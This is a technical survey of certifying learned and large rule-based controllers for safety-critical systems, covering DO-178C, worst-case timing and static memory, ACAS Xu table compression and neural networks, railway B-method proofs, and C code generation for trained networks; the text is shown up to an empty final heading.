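# Learned and large rule-based controllers in safety-critical systems: bounded memory, certified compilation and the limits of verification

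## Guarantees in safety-critical embedded software and what a learned controller changes

Safety-critical embedded software runs inside machines such as aircraft, trains and cars, where a software failure could injure or kill people. Much of it consists of controllers, which are programs that read sensor values at regular intervals and determine the machine's next action. Over several decades, engineers have settled on what such a program should guarantee before it is put into use. It should use a known amount of memory and always finish on time. Its developers should be able to trace everything it does to a written requirement, and the compiled machine code should do what the source code prescribes.

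Engineers developed those guarantees for handwritten programs, but two other kinds of controller now do some of the same jobs. A learned controller's behaviour depends on parameters set by training, usually the weights of a neural network. For safety-critical use, developers normally freeze these parameters before deployment. A rule-based controller follows explicit rules or table entries. There may be millions of them, and an algorithm may have computed them all.

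### The control cycle

A controller runs in a loop. In each cycle it reads its sensors, which on an aircraft might give altitude, speed and the bearing of other traffic. It then computes an action, sends a command to an actuator or a display, and waits for the next cycle. If a cycle starts every 20 milliseconds, the controller must send its command within 20 milliseconds. A correct command that arrives after 25 milliseconds is a failure, because the machine has been acting on an old one in the meantime. An average running time of 5 milliseconds doesn't rule out such a delay, so engineers need to know the longest time that any cycle can take.

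The upper bound on how long a piece of code can take on given hardware is its worst-case execution time, or WCET. A static analysis tool computes it without running the program: it bounds the number of passes through every loop, models the processor's timing and adds up the slowest path. The bound belongs to one executable on one processor, and the same source code can have several. Leroy (2018), in *Trust in compilers, code generators, and software verification tools*, reproduces an analysis of control software from the German engine maker MTU, in which a change of compiler cut the computed worst-case processor load by about 28%. (The comparison flatters the new compiler somewhat, since MTU had run the old one with its optimizations switched off.)

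A controller must also not run out of memory. An ordinary desktop program requests memory while it runs and releases it later, which is called dynamic allocation. In a controller, this can cause three problems. The program may request more memory than the machine has. The free memory may also be sufficient in total but scattered, so that if 100 kilobytes are free in ten separate pieces of 10, a request for 20 fails. This fragmentation tends to build up over hours of operation, so a short test can miss it. Finally, even a successful request takes an unpredictable time, because the allocator has to search for a suitable piece, and this makes the WCET hard to bound. Static allocation avoids all three problems by fixing the address and size of all memory before the program runs.

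The best-known short statement of these habits is *The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which proposes ten rules for safety-critical code that are strict enough for a tool to check. One forbids dynamic allocation after initialization, which is slightly looser than full static allocation because the program may still request memory while it starts up. Another requires every loop to have a fixed upper bound simple enough for a tool to prove. Code that walks along a list of unknown length, for instance, needs a counter that stops it at a set limit and reports an error. The controller's outer loop is exempt, but the tool should prove that it never ends. The rules also ban recursion, where a function calls itself directly or through others. Without recursion, a tool can work out the deepest possible chain of function calls and the most memory those calls can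 occupy at once.

Developers vary in how strictly they follow such rules. *The structure of CompCert*, published by AbsInt, the company that sells the compiler, describes dynamic allocation and recursion as "typically forbidden or limited" in this kind of software. These restrictions also make programs simple enough for an analyser to prove that no division by zero or out-of-range memory access can happen.

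### From requirement to executable

A program can meet every deadline in constant memory and still give an aircraft the wrong commands. Evidence that it behaves correctly comes from linked documents, reviews and tests. In civil aviation, the main guide to producing this evidence is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in December 2011. Europe uses the same text under the name ED-12C. The US aviation regulator's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (FAA, 2017) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show compliance with the law.

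The amount of evidence DO-178C requires depends on how much harm a software failure could cause. Before software development begins, a separate safety assessment assigns the software one of five levels, from A for the most critical to E for software with no bearing on safety. The table takes its effects and example systems from AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, which describes the previous edition, and its DO-178C objective counts from Rapita Systems, a maker of testing tools. The FAA treats the levels of the two editions as consistent.

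| Level | Failure condition | Possible effect | Example | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing | Fly-by-wire | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | Fuel management | 69 |
| C | Major | Discomfort, possibly injuries | Communication with air traffic control | 62 |
| D | Minor | Some inconvenience | Flight data recorder | 26 |
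| E | No safety effect | None | Passenger entertainment | 0 |

The chain begins with system requirements, which come from outside the software team. Engineers refine the ones that concern software into high-level requirements, and reviewers check that each is accurate, consistent with the others and traceable to its parent. This guards against losing or distorting a requirement during refinement. Engineers then write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. These requirements and the software architecture make up the design. Reviewers compare the source code with the design and trace each part of the code to a low-level requirement, which guards against unrequested code. A compiler translates the source code into the executable. Finally, engineers test the executable on the target computer for compliance with the requirements and robustness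 against abnormal inputs.

Compilation is a weak point because the compiler can introduce errors that a review of the source code won't reveal. Leroy cites a three-year campaign with randomly generated test programs that found more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid input. Testing the executable catches some of these errors. A certified compiler gives stronger assurance because it has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program specifies.

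DO-178C does not require every link in the chain at every level. *Explicate '78* (2018), by Holloway and Graydon of NASA, reconstructs the argument that the standard leaves implicit. In their reconstruction, the level D argument rests on the two ends of the chain. The high-level requirements must properly refine the system requirements, and the executable must satisfy the high-level requirements. Level C adds the middle links, which are the low-level requirements and the source code. Level B requires someone other than the author to carry out many of the checks. Level A adds only further grounds for confidence, through more independent checks and more thorough testing. These differences matter a good deal for learned controllers, because their problems arise in the middle links.

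Holloway and Graydon also pointed out an easily overlooked assumption. DO-178C addresses correctness, meaning agreement with requirements, and correctness implies safety only if the requirements already contain everything that safety needs. A separate safety process has to ensure that they do. If the requirements are bad, following the guidance may well produce software that implements them faithfully.

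They were less successful in finding out why particular objectives are there. For many groups of objectives, neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why meeting them should be enough, and the experts who drafted the text agreed on nearly all the objectives but much less on the reasons for them. That did little harm as long as everyone built software in much the same way. It becomes awkward when a developer cannot supply one of the usual links and offers a substitute, because there is no written rationale for judging whether the substitute is as good.

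According to Rapita Systems, developers must qualify a tool when they use it to meet a DO-178C objective and do not verify its output. Qualification is the evidence a regulator requires before developers may rely on that unverified output. It has five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5, and the stricter levels apply to tools that could insert an error into the aircraft's software. These include code generators, which turn a model such as a dataflow diagram or a trained network into source code. A code generator needs TQL-1 for level A software, TQL-2 for level B, TQL-3 for level C and TQL-4 for level D. A checking tool can only miss an error, so TQL-5 usually suffices. At levels A and B, however, it needs TQL-4 if developers also use its result to justify skipping work other than the check it automates. Qualification is a regulatory status, separate from the mathematical proof behind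 a certified compiler, and a tool can have either without the other.

### Controllers whose logic nobody wrote

The simplest neural network for control is a feed-forward network, in which numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes

y = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

W is a grid of fixed weights and b is a list of fixed offsets. Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. With weights 2 and −1, offset 1 and inputs 3 and 4, the sum is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 and the output is 3. If the second input rises to 9, the sum is −2 and the output is 0. The last layer usually omits ReLU, and its outputs may be scores for the possible actions, in which case the controller picks the action with the best score. A layer with 50 inputs and 50 outputs needs 2,500 multiplications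 in every cycle, regardless of the sensor readings.

A rule-based controller is either a list of conditions, each with an action ("if the intruder is closer than this and approaching faster than that, climb"), or a table. To build a table, engineers divide each sensor quantity into steps and store an action, or a score for every action, at each combination. The table grows quickly as quantities are added. Five quantities with 40 steps each give 40^5, or about 102 million, combinations. Software fills in tables this large. For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, an optimization algorithm computed the entries.

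Both kinds of controller break the link in the chain between low-level requirements and code. In hand-written software, each line of code is written to meet a low-level requirement, and a reviewer can compare the two. No requirement specifies that weight number 4,017 should be 0.83, or what one particular entry among a hundred million should be. The controller's behaviour is determined by numbers that a procedure produced. The code around them is short and nearly the same whatever the controller does, so a reviewer could approve every line and learn almost nothing about how the aircraft will behave.

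*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with rules for AI, describes the same gap: no low-level design leads from the requirements to the weights. It also argues that networks are non-deterministic and so cannot be tested repeatably, but this claim is too broad. A frozen feed-forward network on fixed hardware and software, with its operations in a fixed order, always gives the same output for the same input. The link between the network and its requirements is statistical, because training makes good behaviour likely across the data and nobody has derived that behaviour case by case.

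DO-178C covers numbers stored separately from code, which it calls parameter data items, and one of its objectives is that a file of them be correct and complete. An engineer can look up the right value for an ordinary setting, such as the fuel capacity of a particular aircraft, but no such reference value exists for a weight. Table entries fall somewhere in between. Each entry specifies an action for a particular situation, so a person or a program can judge it separately, whereas a weight has meaning only in combination with all the others.

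Developers of learned systems have responded by attaching requirements to the network as a whole. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) reports a project that set requirements for the estimator's performance, stability and robustness, described its operating conditions, and used both as DO-178C high-level requirements for the software. A description of the trained model's architecture and parameters then served as the implementers' specification. They can show that the code matches this description, but showing that the description is right requires evidence about the trained network.

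The training software raises a similar difficulty. Its output, the weights, ends up in the aircraft, so a plain reading of the criteria puts the software among the tools that need the strictest qualification. Developers can avoid that qualification by verifying the trained network, but then they need something to verify it against. European guidance on machine learning has so far been cautious. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) note in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that both the European regulator's concept paper and the draft standard ED-324 go no further than Major and Minor failure conditions (levels C and D).

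### Rounding

Computers store most fractional numbers, including network weights, in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Because results are rounded to fit, the order of additions can change the sum, unlike in exact arithmetic. Single precision, a common choice for networks, keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent 2^24 (16,777,216) but rounds 2^24 + 1 back to 2^24. A computer using single precision therefore gets 0 if it works out 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first and then adds the 1.

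This applies especially to a network, because it consists largely of long sums. The software that trained the network may add 50 products in one order and the code on the aircraft in another. Valot and colleagues point to further causes, such as processors that multiply and add in a single step, or that hold intermediate results with extra digits until the compiler moves them to memory. Leroy gives a small C program that computes x + 1.0 twice from the same x and can get unequal results, because one has been rounded to 64 bits while the other is still in an 80-bit register. These discrepancies are usually tiny, but they matter when two actions have nearly equal scores, because a difference in the last digit can then change which one the controller picks. They also matter to anyone who has proved something about the network using exact arithmetic.

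### Four views of where the guarantee should rest

Engineers disagree about what should replace the missing links. Some keep the controller as a table or rule set, however large, because a program can check each entry. Others use a frozen network, which has fixed memory and a fixed sequence of operations, so the established methods for timing, memory and translation apply to it much as they do to any other program. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this second kind, which turns a trained network into C code whose WCET an analyser can estimate, though the memory on the board still limits the size of the network.

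Static code is evidence that the network runs predictably, but not that its outputs are good. A third camp therefore relies on tools that try to prove that the network's outputs meet a condition for every input in a given range. The last camp trusts a runtime monitor, a small program that checks each action before it takes effect and substitutes a safe one where necessary, so that the controller can remain unverified. Projects often combine these approaches. A team might generate static code from a network, prove a few properties of it and still place a monitor between the network and the actuators.

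## First view: keep the controller as a table or rule set that can be checked

One argument for tables is that engineers can check, compare and correct the action for each situation individually, which they cannot do with the weights of a neural network. A program that tests a million situations a second can check every entry in a table of 120 million in two minutes. Engineers can also compare two versions of the table and list every situation in which the action has changed. If an investigator asks why an aircraft turned left, engineers can find the entries that caused the turn and correct them without changing the rest.

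The timing is also simple. The controller rounds each sensor value to the nearest step, uses the step numbers to calculate the entry's location in memory, and reads the entry. This takes the same amount of arithmetic for any sensor values. The table never changes size, so it can be allocated statically.

### The ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu takes this approach about as far as it can go. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its horizontal logic, the part that advises an aircraft to turn. The table has seven inputs:

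- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory, which helps to keep successive advisories consistent

For each combination, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), a weak left or weak right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or strong right turn at 3 degrees per second.

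An algorithm called dynamic programming computed the scores. It needs a model that gives the probability of each next situation after each action, and a penalty for every undesirable event, such as a collision or an unnecessary alert. In its simplest form, the score of action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

R is the immediate reward, which is negative for a penalty. P is the probability of moving to situation s′, and the maximum is the score of the best action there. Suppose a left turn carries a penalty of 2. It leads with probability 0.9 to a situation whose best score is −1, and with probability 0.1 to one whose best score is −50. The turn scores −2 − 0.9 − 5 = −7.9. The algorithm works backwards from situations whose outcome is settled until it has scored every action in every situation. In flight, the controller picks the advisory with the highest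 score.

The first table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The developers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points in regions where the scores change smoothly. That left 120 million situations with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which still need over 2 GB. Modern hardware could hold that much, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted to use older ones. Those have no formal memory limit, but Julian and colleagues thought that anything under about 120 MB would do, which meant shrinking the table by roughly another factor of 20.

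### Compressing a table while keeping its entries

Earlier work on ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, had found two ways to save space. Storing each score in two bytes instead of four made no appreciable difference to performance. Many situations also had identical scores, so the file could store a repeated block once and refer to it wherever it recurred. These savings were enough for ACAS Xa, which gives only vertical advisories, but the horizontal tables of ACAS Xu are much larger.

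In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried compressing the table with a method they called origami. They split it into 25 smaller tables, one for each pair of previous and current advisory. They subtracted each table's lowest scores along the time input and stored those scores separately as an offset. Many of the resulting tables looked alike, and some tables for left turns were near mirror images of those for right turns. The program kept one table from each group that matched within a chosen tolerance. To recover a score, it reads the shared table and adds the offset, which takes about 30% longer than a direct lookup.

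They then simulated more than 1.5 million encounters with the original table and with four compressed versions.

| Shared tables kept | Size | Situations whose best advisory changed | Probability of an alert in an encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (original) | over 2 GB | none | 55.5% |
| 15 | 813 MB | 0.34% | 55.5% |
| 8 | 493 MB | 0.36% | 55.6% |
| 7 | 447 MB | 5.98% | 65.3% |
| 1 | 173 MB | 11.61% | 62.6% |

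The 493 MB version supports the first view well because it is far smaller than the original, behaves almost identically, and would let an engineer list and review every situation where the advice differs. But it is four times too big for the older computers. Even the smallest version is too big, and it changes the best advisory in more than a tenth of all situations. Decision trees did not solve the problem either. Julian and colleagues found that trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table in over 6% of situations. They turned to neural networks, which needed only a few megabytes.

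### Railway interlocking and the B method

People still write some very large rule sets by hand, and railways have the longest experience of checking them. An interlocking is the system that lets a train enter a route through a station only when the route is safe. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which engineers specify the rules as a table of routes. For each route, the table lists the conflicting routes, the required positions of the points (the movable rails) and the required states of the signals. A row might require points 5 to lie straight, points 7 to diverge and routes 3 and 8 to be free. A signalling engineer can compare that row with a track plan.

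Several metro builders use the B method to develop software that controls train movements. Developers first write a mathematical specification of what the software must guarantee, for example that a train always stops before the end of the track it has permission to use. They then rewrite the specification in increasingly detailed versions. For each new version, a tool produces proof obligations, statements that must be true for it to satisfy the previous one. Once the developers have proved them all, a code generator translates the final version into the programming language Ada.

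The best-known example is Line 14 of the Paris metro, which is driverless. Its safety-critical software took over 115,000 lines of B and produced 27,800 proof obligations. The tool proved more than 90% of these automatically, and people had to work on about 8%. The developers did no unit testing of the safety-critical parts, because the proofs took its place, although they still tested the integrated system. According to *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020), nobody has found a bug in the proved software since, either in testing or in service from October 1998. (Much of this history comes from people close to the method. One of ter Beek's co-authors works for CLEARSY, the company behind the main B tool.)

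The B method connects code to its specification through a chain of proofs, a link that learned controllers lack. But it requires people to be able to state what each part of the software is for, which they can do for a braking rule but not for a single ACAS Xu score.

Checking an interlocking as a whole is harder than checking its rows, because a sequence of events might lead two trains to collide even though each row looks right. A model checker looks for such sequences by exploring every state the system can reach, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Fifty points and signals with two positions each allow 2^50, or about 10^15, combinations before any trains are added. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) reports a successful check of 137 properties on one station of realistic size, but leaves larger stations with several communicating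 interlockings to future work. For large stations, *Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking* (2016) instead checks a sample of simulated runs and reports a level of confidence in the result, so it can't guarantee that no unsafe sequence exists.

Engineers have since pushed the limit much further. Ter Beek and colleagues describe tools that examine only the part of a station that matters for a given property. Other tools avoid listing every state by using induction to prove that a safe stretch of operation always leads to another safe state. The Paris operator RATP has used formal verification in production on the interlockings of metro lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. These methods benefit from the layout of a station, because the safety of one junction depends mostly on the equipment near it. Less of ACAS Xu can be left out of a check, because each of its scores depends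 on all seven inputs.

### Controllers computed from a specification

A table can also come with a proof from the start. In controller synthesis, engineers write down a requirement, such as "reach the goal and never touch an obstacle", and an algorithm computes a controller that meets it. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, use a standard form of this technique. It divides the possible positions, angles and speeds into small cells. For each cell and action, it works out every cell the machine could be in at the next time step, allowing for disturbances such as wind. It then collects the cells from which success is certain:

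1. Start with the cells that lie inside the goal.
2. Add every obstacle-free cell from which some action is certain to lead into the collection, and record the actions that do so.
3. Repeat until there are no more cells to add.

The recorded actions form the controller. It provably meets the requirement if the model of the machine is right, but it can be very large. For a simulated car described by five quantities, the table had 1.69 billion cell-action pairs and took up 47 GB.

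One remedy is to turn the table into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for this. At each step, the tool chooses the question that splits the states into the two most uniform groups. It measures uniformity by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of a group's states with a particular action and the sum runs over all actions. Entropy is zero when every state in a group has the same action. The tool keeps splitting until every final group has zero entropy, whereas trees in machine learning usually stop before a perfect fit because they have to handle new data. The finished tree gives the same action as the table in every state, so the original proof still applies.

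The tool can save more space when the controller allows several actions in a state, because it needs to keep only one. The controller still meets a safety requirement, since all the allowed actions were safe. The table below counts the nodes (questions and final actions) in each tree. It also includes binary decision diagrams, a related format that branches on single bits.

| Controller | States in table | Tree with all allowed actions | Tree with one action per state | Decision diagram |
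|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 17,297 | 7 | 1,012 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 6,347 | 229 | 2,313 |
| Road traffic | 16,639,662 | 12,573 | 195 | did not finish |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 338,389 | 43,195 | 10,574 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 913,857 | no choice to remove | 769,098 |

The heating tree has three tests covering two rooms, so its users could do without the temperature sensors in the other eight. The aircraft controller hardly became more readable. Later versions of the tool have improved some results, but *dtControl 2.0* (2021) still reports a controller with 303,427 states whose tree needed 150,341 nodes. A tree is small only when large groups of states share an action. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) uses the same kind of regularity by merging neighbouring cells with identical allowed actions into larger boxes before it builds the tree.

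*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) accepts a small, bounded loss of performance in return for a simpler tree. In its example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without sliding into obstacles. An exact tree from the older tool has 33 nodes. If the probability of success may fall by up to 0.001, five nodes are enough to send the robot up to the top edge, then right, then down. This route is easy to explain, but the robot will sometimes slide into an obstacle that the best controller would have avoided. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the application. In the ACAS Xu simulations, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the original table was about 0.00015 per encounter, so a tolerance of 0.001 would be more than six times that risk.

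Majumdar and colleagues compress the table with a neural network and still keep the proof. They train the network on every state in the table, then run it on all of them. If it picks an action that the table doesn't allow, they store that state with its original allowed actions. At run time, the controller uses the stored actions for those states and the network's choice for all others, so it always takes an allowed action. Each allowed action leads to cells that the synthesis algorithm had added earlier, so every step brings the machine closer to the goal. The compressed controller therefore succeeds from exactly the same starting states as the original.

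For the five-quantity car, the reported memory use fell from 47 GB to about 1.5 MB. The smaller figure appears to cover only the network, because two other systems with different shares of exceptions have identical compressed sizes. The car's exceptions make up 0.45% of its states, and a proportional share of the original table would be about 210 MB. Storing a single allowed action for each exception would take less memory without affecting the argument. The proof also depends on the model of the car, which was built from sampled trajectories in these experiments, so the proof holds only with a certain statistical confidence.

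### Rules as code and rules as data

The dtControl tool can write its tree as C code, with one "if" statement per question. The rules are then part of the program, and a certified compiler's proof covers each of them. Developers can also put the same rules in a data file and write a small interpreter that looks them up. The compiler's proof then covers only the interpreter, so if an entry in the file wrongly calls for a left turn, the aircraft will turn left even though the interpreter was compiled correctly.

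Proof of a larger program can have the same limit. CLEARSY's *Formal methods for Railways* (2020) describes the largest program written in B at the time, which produced more than 300,000 lines of Ada. The program is a compiler, and an interpreter runs the applications it translates. Proving the compiler correct does not show that those applications are correct.

Developers still often have good reasons to use data. For example, a supplier can reuse one program on many metro lines by changing only the description of the track. *Formal Data Validation with Event-B* (2012) describes a metro system that loads its configuration through messages while it is running.

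Under DO-178C, such a file is a parameter data item. Developers may verify it separately from the program if testing shows that the program correctly handles any file with the agreed structure and copes with invalid files, and if all the behaviour that results from the file's contents can be verified. Otherwise, they have to verify the program and the file together. The condition on behaviour is easy to meet for a fuel capacity but harder for the ACAS Xu table, whose contents determine nearly everything the controller does.

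Railway engineers have the most experience validating data of this kind. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (2012) reports that checking 100,000 items against 200 rules by hand usually took more than six months. Engineers now write the rules in B's mathematical notation, and a solver tests the data against them. According to ter Beek and colleagues, engineers in an early trial at Siemens expected the solver to find three errors in deliberately corrupted data, and it found four.

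*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) gives an example from the European train control system. One rule requires any two transponders in the same group on the same stretch of track to be at least 5 metres apart, and the solver checks it on a demonstration-sized database in about seven seconds. The language model Claude drafted the rules, and people review them. Lecomte and Germain catalogued 147 rules from the official specifications, but only 43 can be checked from the decoded track data. The other 104 depend on factors such as how onboard equipment reacts or how staff operate the line.

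Even those 43 rules have a specification of what the data should be, which ACAS Xu lacks. A program could recompute each ACAS Xu score from the dynamic programming equation, but it would need the full table, because thinning removed many of the neighbouring situations that the equation refers to. It could also look for entries that are clearly wrong, such as a turn towards a close intruder. Either check would be useful, but neither would show that the penalties or the model of aircraft motion were right.

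### What checking every entry leaves out

Aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. ACAS Xu uses the nearest one, so an entry computed for one situation also determines the response in all the situations around it. Julian, Lopez and colleagues show a simulated encounter in which this probably mattered. The table gave its first alert slightly too late, then reversed the direction of the turn, and the aircraft had a near mid-air collision. A network trained on the same table, whose output varies smoothly between grid points, alerted sooner and the aircraft passed safely. Synthesized controllers can avoid this problem because the algorithm that builds them covers every position within a cell, while the ACAS Xu scores were computed only for the grid points.

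The controller also combines entries. Because its sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu considers several likely situations, weights their scores by probability and picks the advisory with the best total. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, a left turn scores 10, a right turn 0 and flying straight 9. In the second, left scores 0, right 10 and straight 9. Flying straight has the best total, although it is the best choice in neither situation. Checking the best action in each entry would not reveal that the system chooses to fly straight. With several intruders, the system combines scores again, for example by adding them across intruders.

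It does this partly because a table for two intruders would be far too large. Even one extra input with ten steps would make the present table ten times larger, at more than 20 GB. Compression can postpone the problem only if the entries follow a pattern.

People may be able to read every line of a rule set without understanding what it does. Kinská and colleagues point out that even experts cannot make sense of a table with millions of rows. Ashok and colleagues converted a cruise-control table with 295,615 states into a tree with three nodes. The tree made it obvious that the car would slow down when the vehicle in front was far away, which nobody had intended. The table contained the same behaviour, but checking each entry against the model would not have exposed it, because the mistake was in the model.

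## Second view: a trained network is fixed code and can be treated as such

A frozen feed-forward network is an unusually regular program. Its layers have fixed sizes, so every loop runs a known number of times and every array has a known length. It needs no recursion, and its only conditional is ReLU's comparison with zero. Much handwritten control code is harder to analyse because the length of its execution path depends on the sensor readings.

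Engineers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA have done the most to exploit this regularity. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) presents a code generator that turns a trained feed-forward network into C. ISAE-SUPAERO's *Soutenance de thèse* (2024), a summary of the doctoral thesis behind the tool, lists four aims that ordinary machine-learning development struggles to meet: describing precisely what the network computes, producing code that keeps this meaning and can be traced back to the description, making the code's timing predictable, and using the hardware efficiently. The work starts from a network that someone else has already trained and verified, and its aims don't include checking whether the network gives good advice.

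### From the ACAS Xu table to a network

ACAS Xu illustrates why a developer might want a network. No compressed version of its table was both small enough for older aircraft computers and accurate enough, so Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the table's scores from the same seven inputs.

Training normally minimizes the mean squared error, the average of (predicted score − true score)². This measure ignores the direction of an error, which can affect which advisory the aircraft gets. Suppose the best advisory has a score of −5.0 and the next best −5.2. If the network predicts −5.15 and −5.05, both errors are only 0.15, but the order flips and the aircraft gets the second-best advisory. If it predicts −4.85 and −5.35, the errors are just as large, but the aircraft still gets the best one.

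Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss. It multiplies the squared error by an extra factor whenever the network scores the best advisory too low or another advisory too high. The factor is four times larger for the best advisory, to balance the four others. The network kept the table's turn advisories in 90–94% of situations with this loss, compared with 72–74% with the ordinary loss. Training the network only to name the best advisory would not have been enough, because ACAS Xu adds up scores across several likely situations.

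The first network had six hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and about 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the space the table needs. Its best advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points, or about 2.4 million situations. The network still did slightly better than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but each evaluation took 50 times as long as a table lookup.

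That delay was a serious problem because, with up to 30 intruders and several likely situations for each, the system may need hundreds of evaluations within the second between advisories. One evaluation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, and older aircraft computers are slower. Julian and colleagues first tried removing the connections with the smallest weights, but the errors had doubled by the time 60% of the connections were gone. They then split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, so that only one has to run for any given situation.

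They compared the small networks with a revised table in 10 million encounters, so the two halves of the results below are not directly comparable.

| Controller | Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 155 | 55.5% | 0.7% | 1 |
| One large network | 127 | 53.1% | 0.7% | 50 |
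| Revised table | 147 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 1 |
| 45 small networks, first attempt | 185 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 0.97 |
| 45 small networks, final version | 145 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 0.97 |

The first set of small networks was clearly less safe than the table, for two reasons. First, the table heavily penalized ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. Scores jumped by at least 15 points at the edge of the region where this penalty applied, and a network reproduces such a jump badly because its output is continuous. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had ordinary code subtract it afterwards. Second, the asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so the adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the scores during flight no longer changed the advice as intended. The final networks therefore learned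 from the adjusted choices.

The final networks had 21 fewer near mid-air collisions than the table in 10 million encounters, a difference that could easily be chance. The result still shows that networks a thousandth of the table's size can match its overall safety in simulation, if developers look closely at where the networks fail.

### The memory one network needs

Researchers who study ACAS Xu have mostly used a slightly different set of 45 networks. Each has 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and 5 outputs. The two missing inputs determine which network to run. The first hidden layer has 5 × 50 weights and 50 offsets, or 300 parameters. Each of the next five has 50 × 50 weights and 50 offsets, or 12,750 parameters across the five. The output layer has 50 × 5 weights and 5 offsets, or 255 parameters. Each network therefore has 13,305 parameters and, at four bytes per parameter in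 single precision, occupies 53,220 bytes.

The program also needs room for intermediate results. A layer can't overwrite its input while it is working, because each output depends on every input, but it can overwrite the results from two layers back. Two buffers of 50 numbers are enough, with each layer reading from one and writing to the other. They take 200 bytes each, so the network fits in 53,620 bytes plus a little for the code, the loop counters and the input.

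Published footprints for "the ACAS Xu network" can refer to quite different things:

| Networks | Parameters | Size in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| One large network | about 600,000 | 2.4 MB |
| 45 networks with six hidden layers of 45 | 488,250 | 1.95 MB |
| One network with six hidden layers of 50 | 13,305 | 53 KB |
| 45 networks with six hidden layers of 50 | 598,725 | 2.4 MB |

The simulations above used the large network and the 45-unit networks. All these versions are far smaller than the 120 MB that ACAS Xu's developers had hoped to reach.

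### Generating the code

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues describe how ACETONE works internally. With buffer planning and timing analysis included, the route from a trained network to an analysed program has five steps:

1. A parser reads the network from a file, in ONNX or one of three other formats. It records what each layer computes, which layers supply its inputs and which ones use its output.
2. The generator puts the layers in an order in which each comes after all those it depends on.
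3. It assigns every intermediate result to a buffer with a fixed size and address.
4. It fills in a C template for each layer and writes the weights out as constant arrays.
5. A compiler produces the executable, and an analyser bounds its WCET.

Buffer planning takes more thought when a network branches. Suppose layer A feeds layers B and C, and layer D joins their results. A, B and C each produce 400 bytes and D produces 800, so separate buffers would take 2,000 bytes. But A's result is no longer needed once B and C have finished, so the planner can place A's buffer inside the 800 bytes reserved for D, which reduces the total to 1,600. An allocator that made such decisions during flight might have enough free memory in total but no single block large enough for the next result. With a planner, every size and lifetime is fixed in advance, so developers learn before the program runs if the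 results don't fit.

*te-comp* (2026), a compiler for small microcontrollers, puts all intermediate results into one static block and the weights into read-only memory. It also records the size of the block in a file, so an engineer can compare it with the memory on the device.

The generated code is short. A 50-unit layer of the ACAS Xu network might look like this:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < 50; i++) {
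    float s = b2[i];
    for (int j = 0; j < 50; j++)
        s += w2[i][j] * in[j];
    out[i] = s > 0 ? s : 0;
}
```

If an analyser finds that one pass through the inner loop takes at most 20 cycles and the rest of each outer pass takes at most 30, the layer takes at most 50 × (50 × 20 + 30) = 51,500 cycles. Adding up the layers' bounds gives a bound for the network.

Other generators produce code of the same kind. The one in *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) writes a single nested loop per layer, with no memory allocation, no recursion and no data-dependent branches except ReLU. In the paper's tests with 32-unit layers, each extra hidden layer added 546 bytes of code, and a network with eight hidden layers needed 4,669 bytes. A reviewer can read all of this code, but the weights are still as hard to interpret as before.

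### How long the network takes

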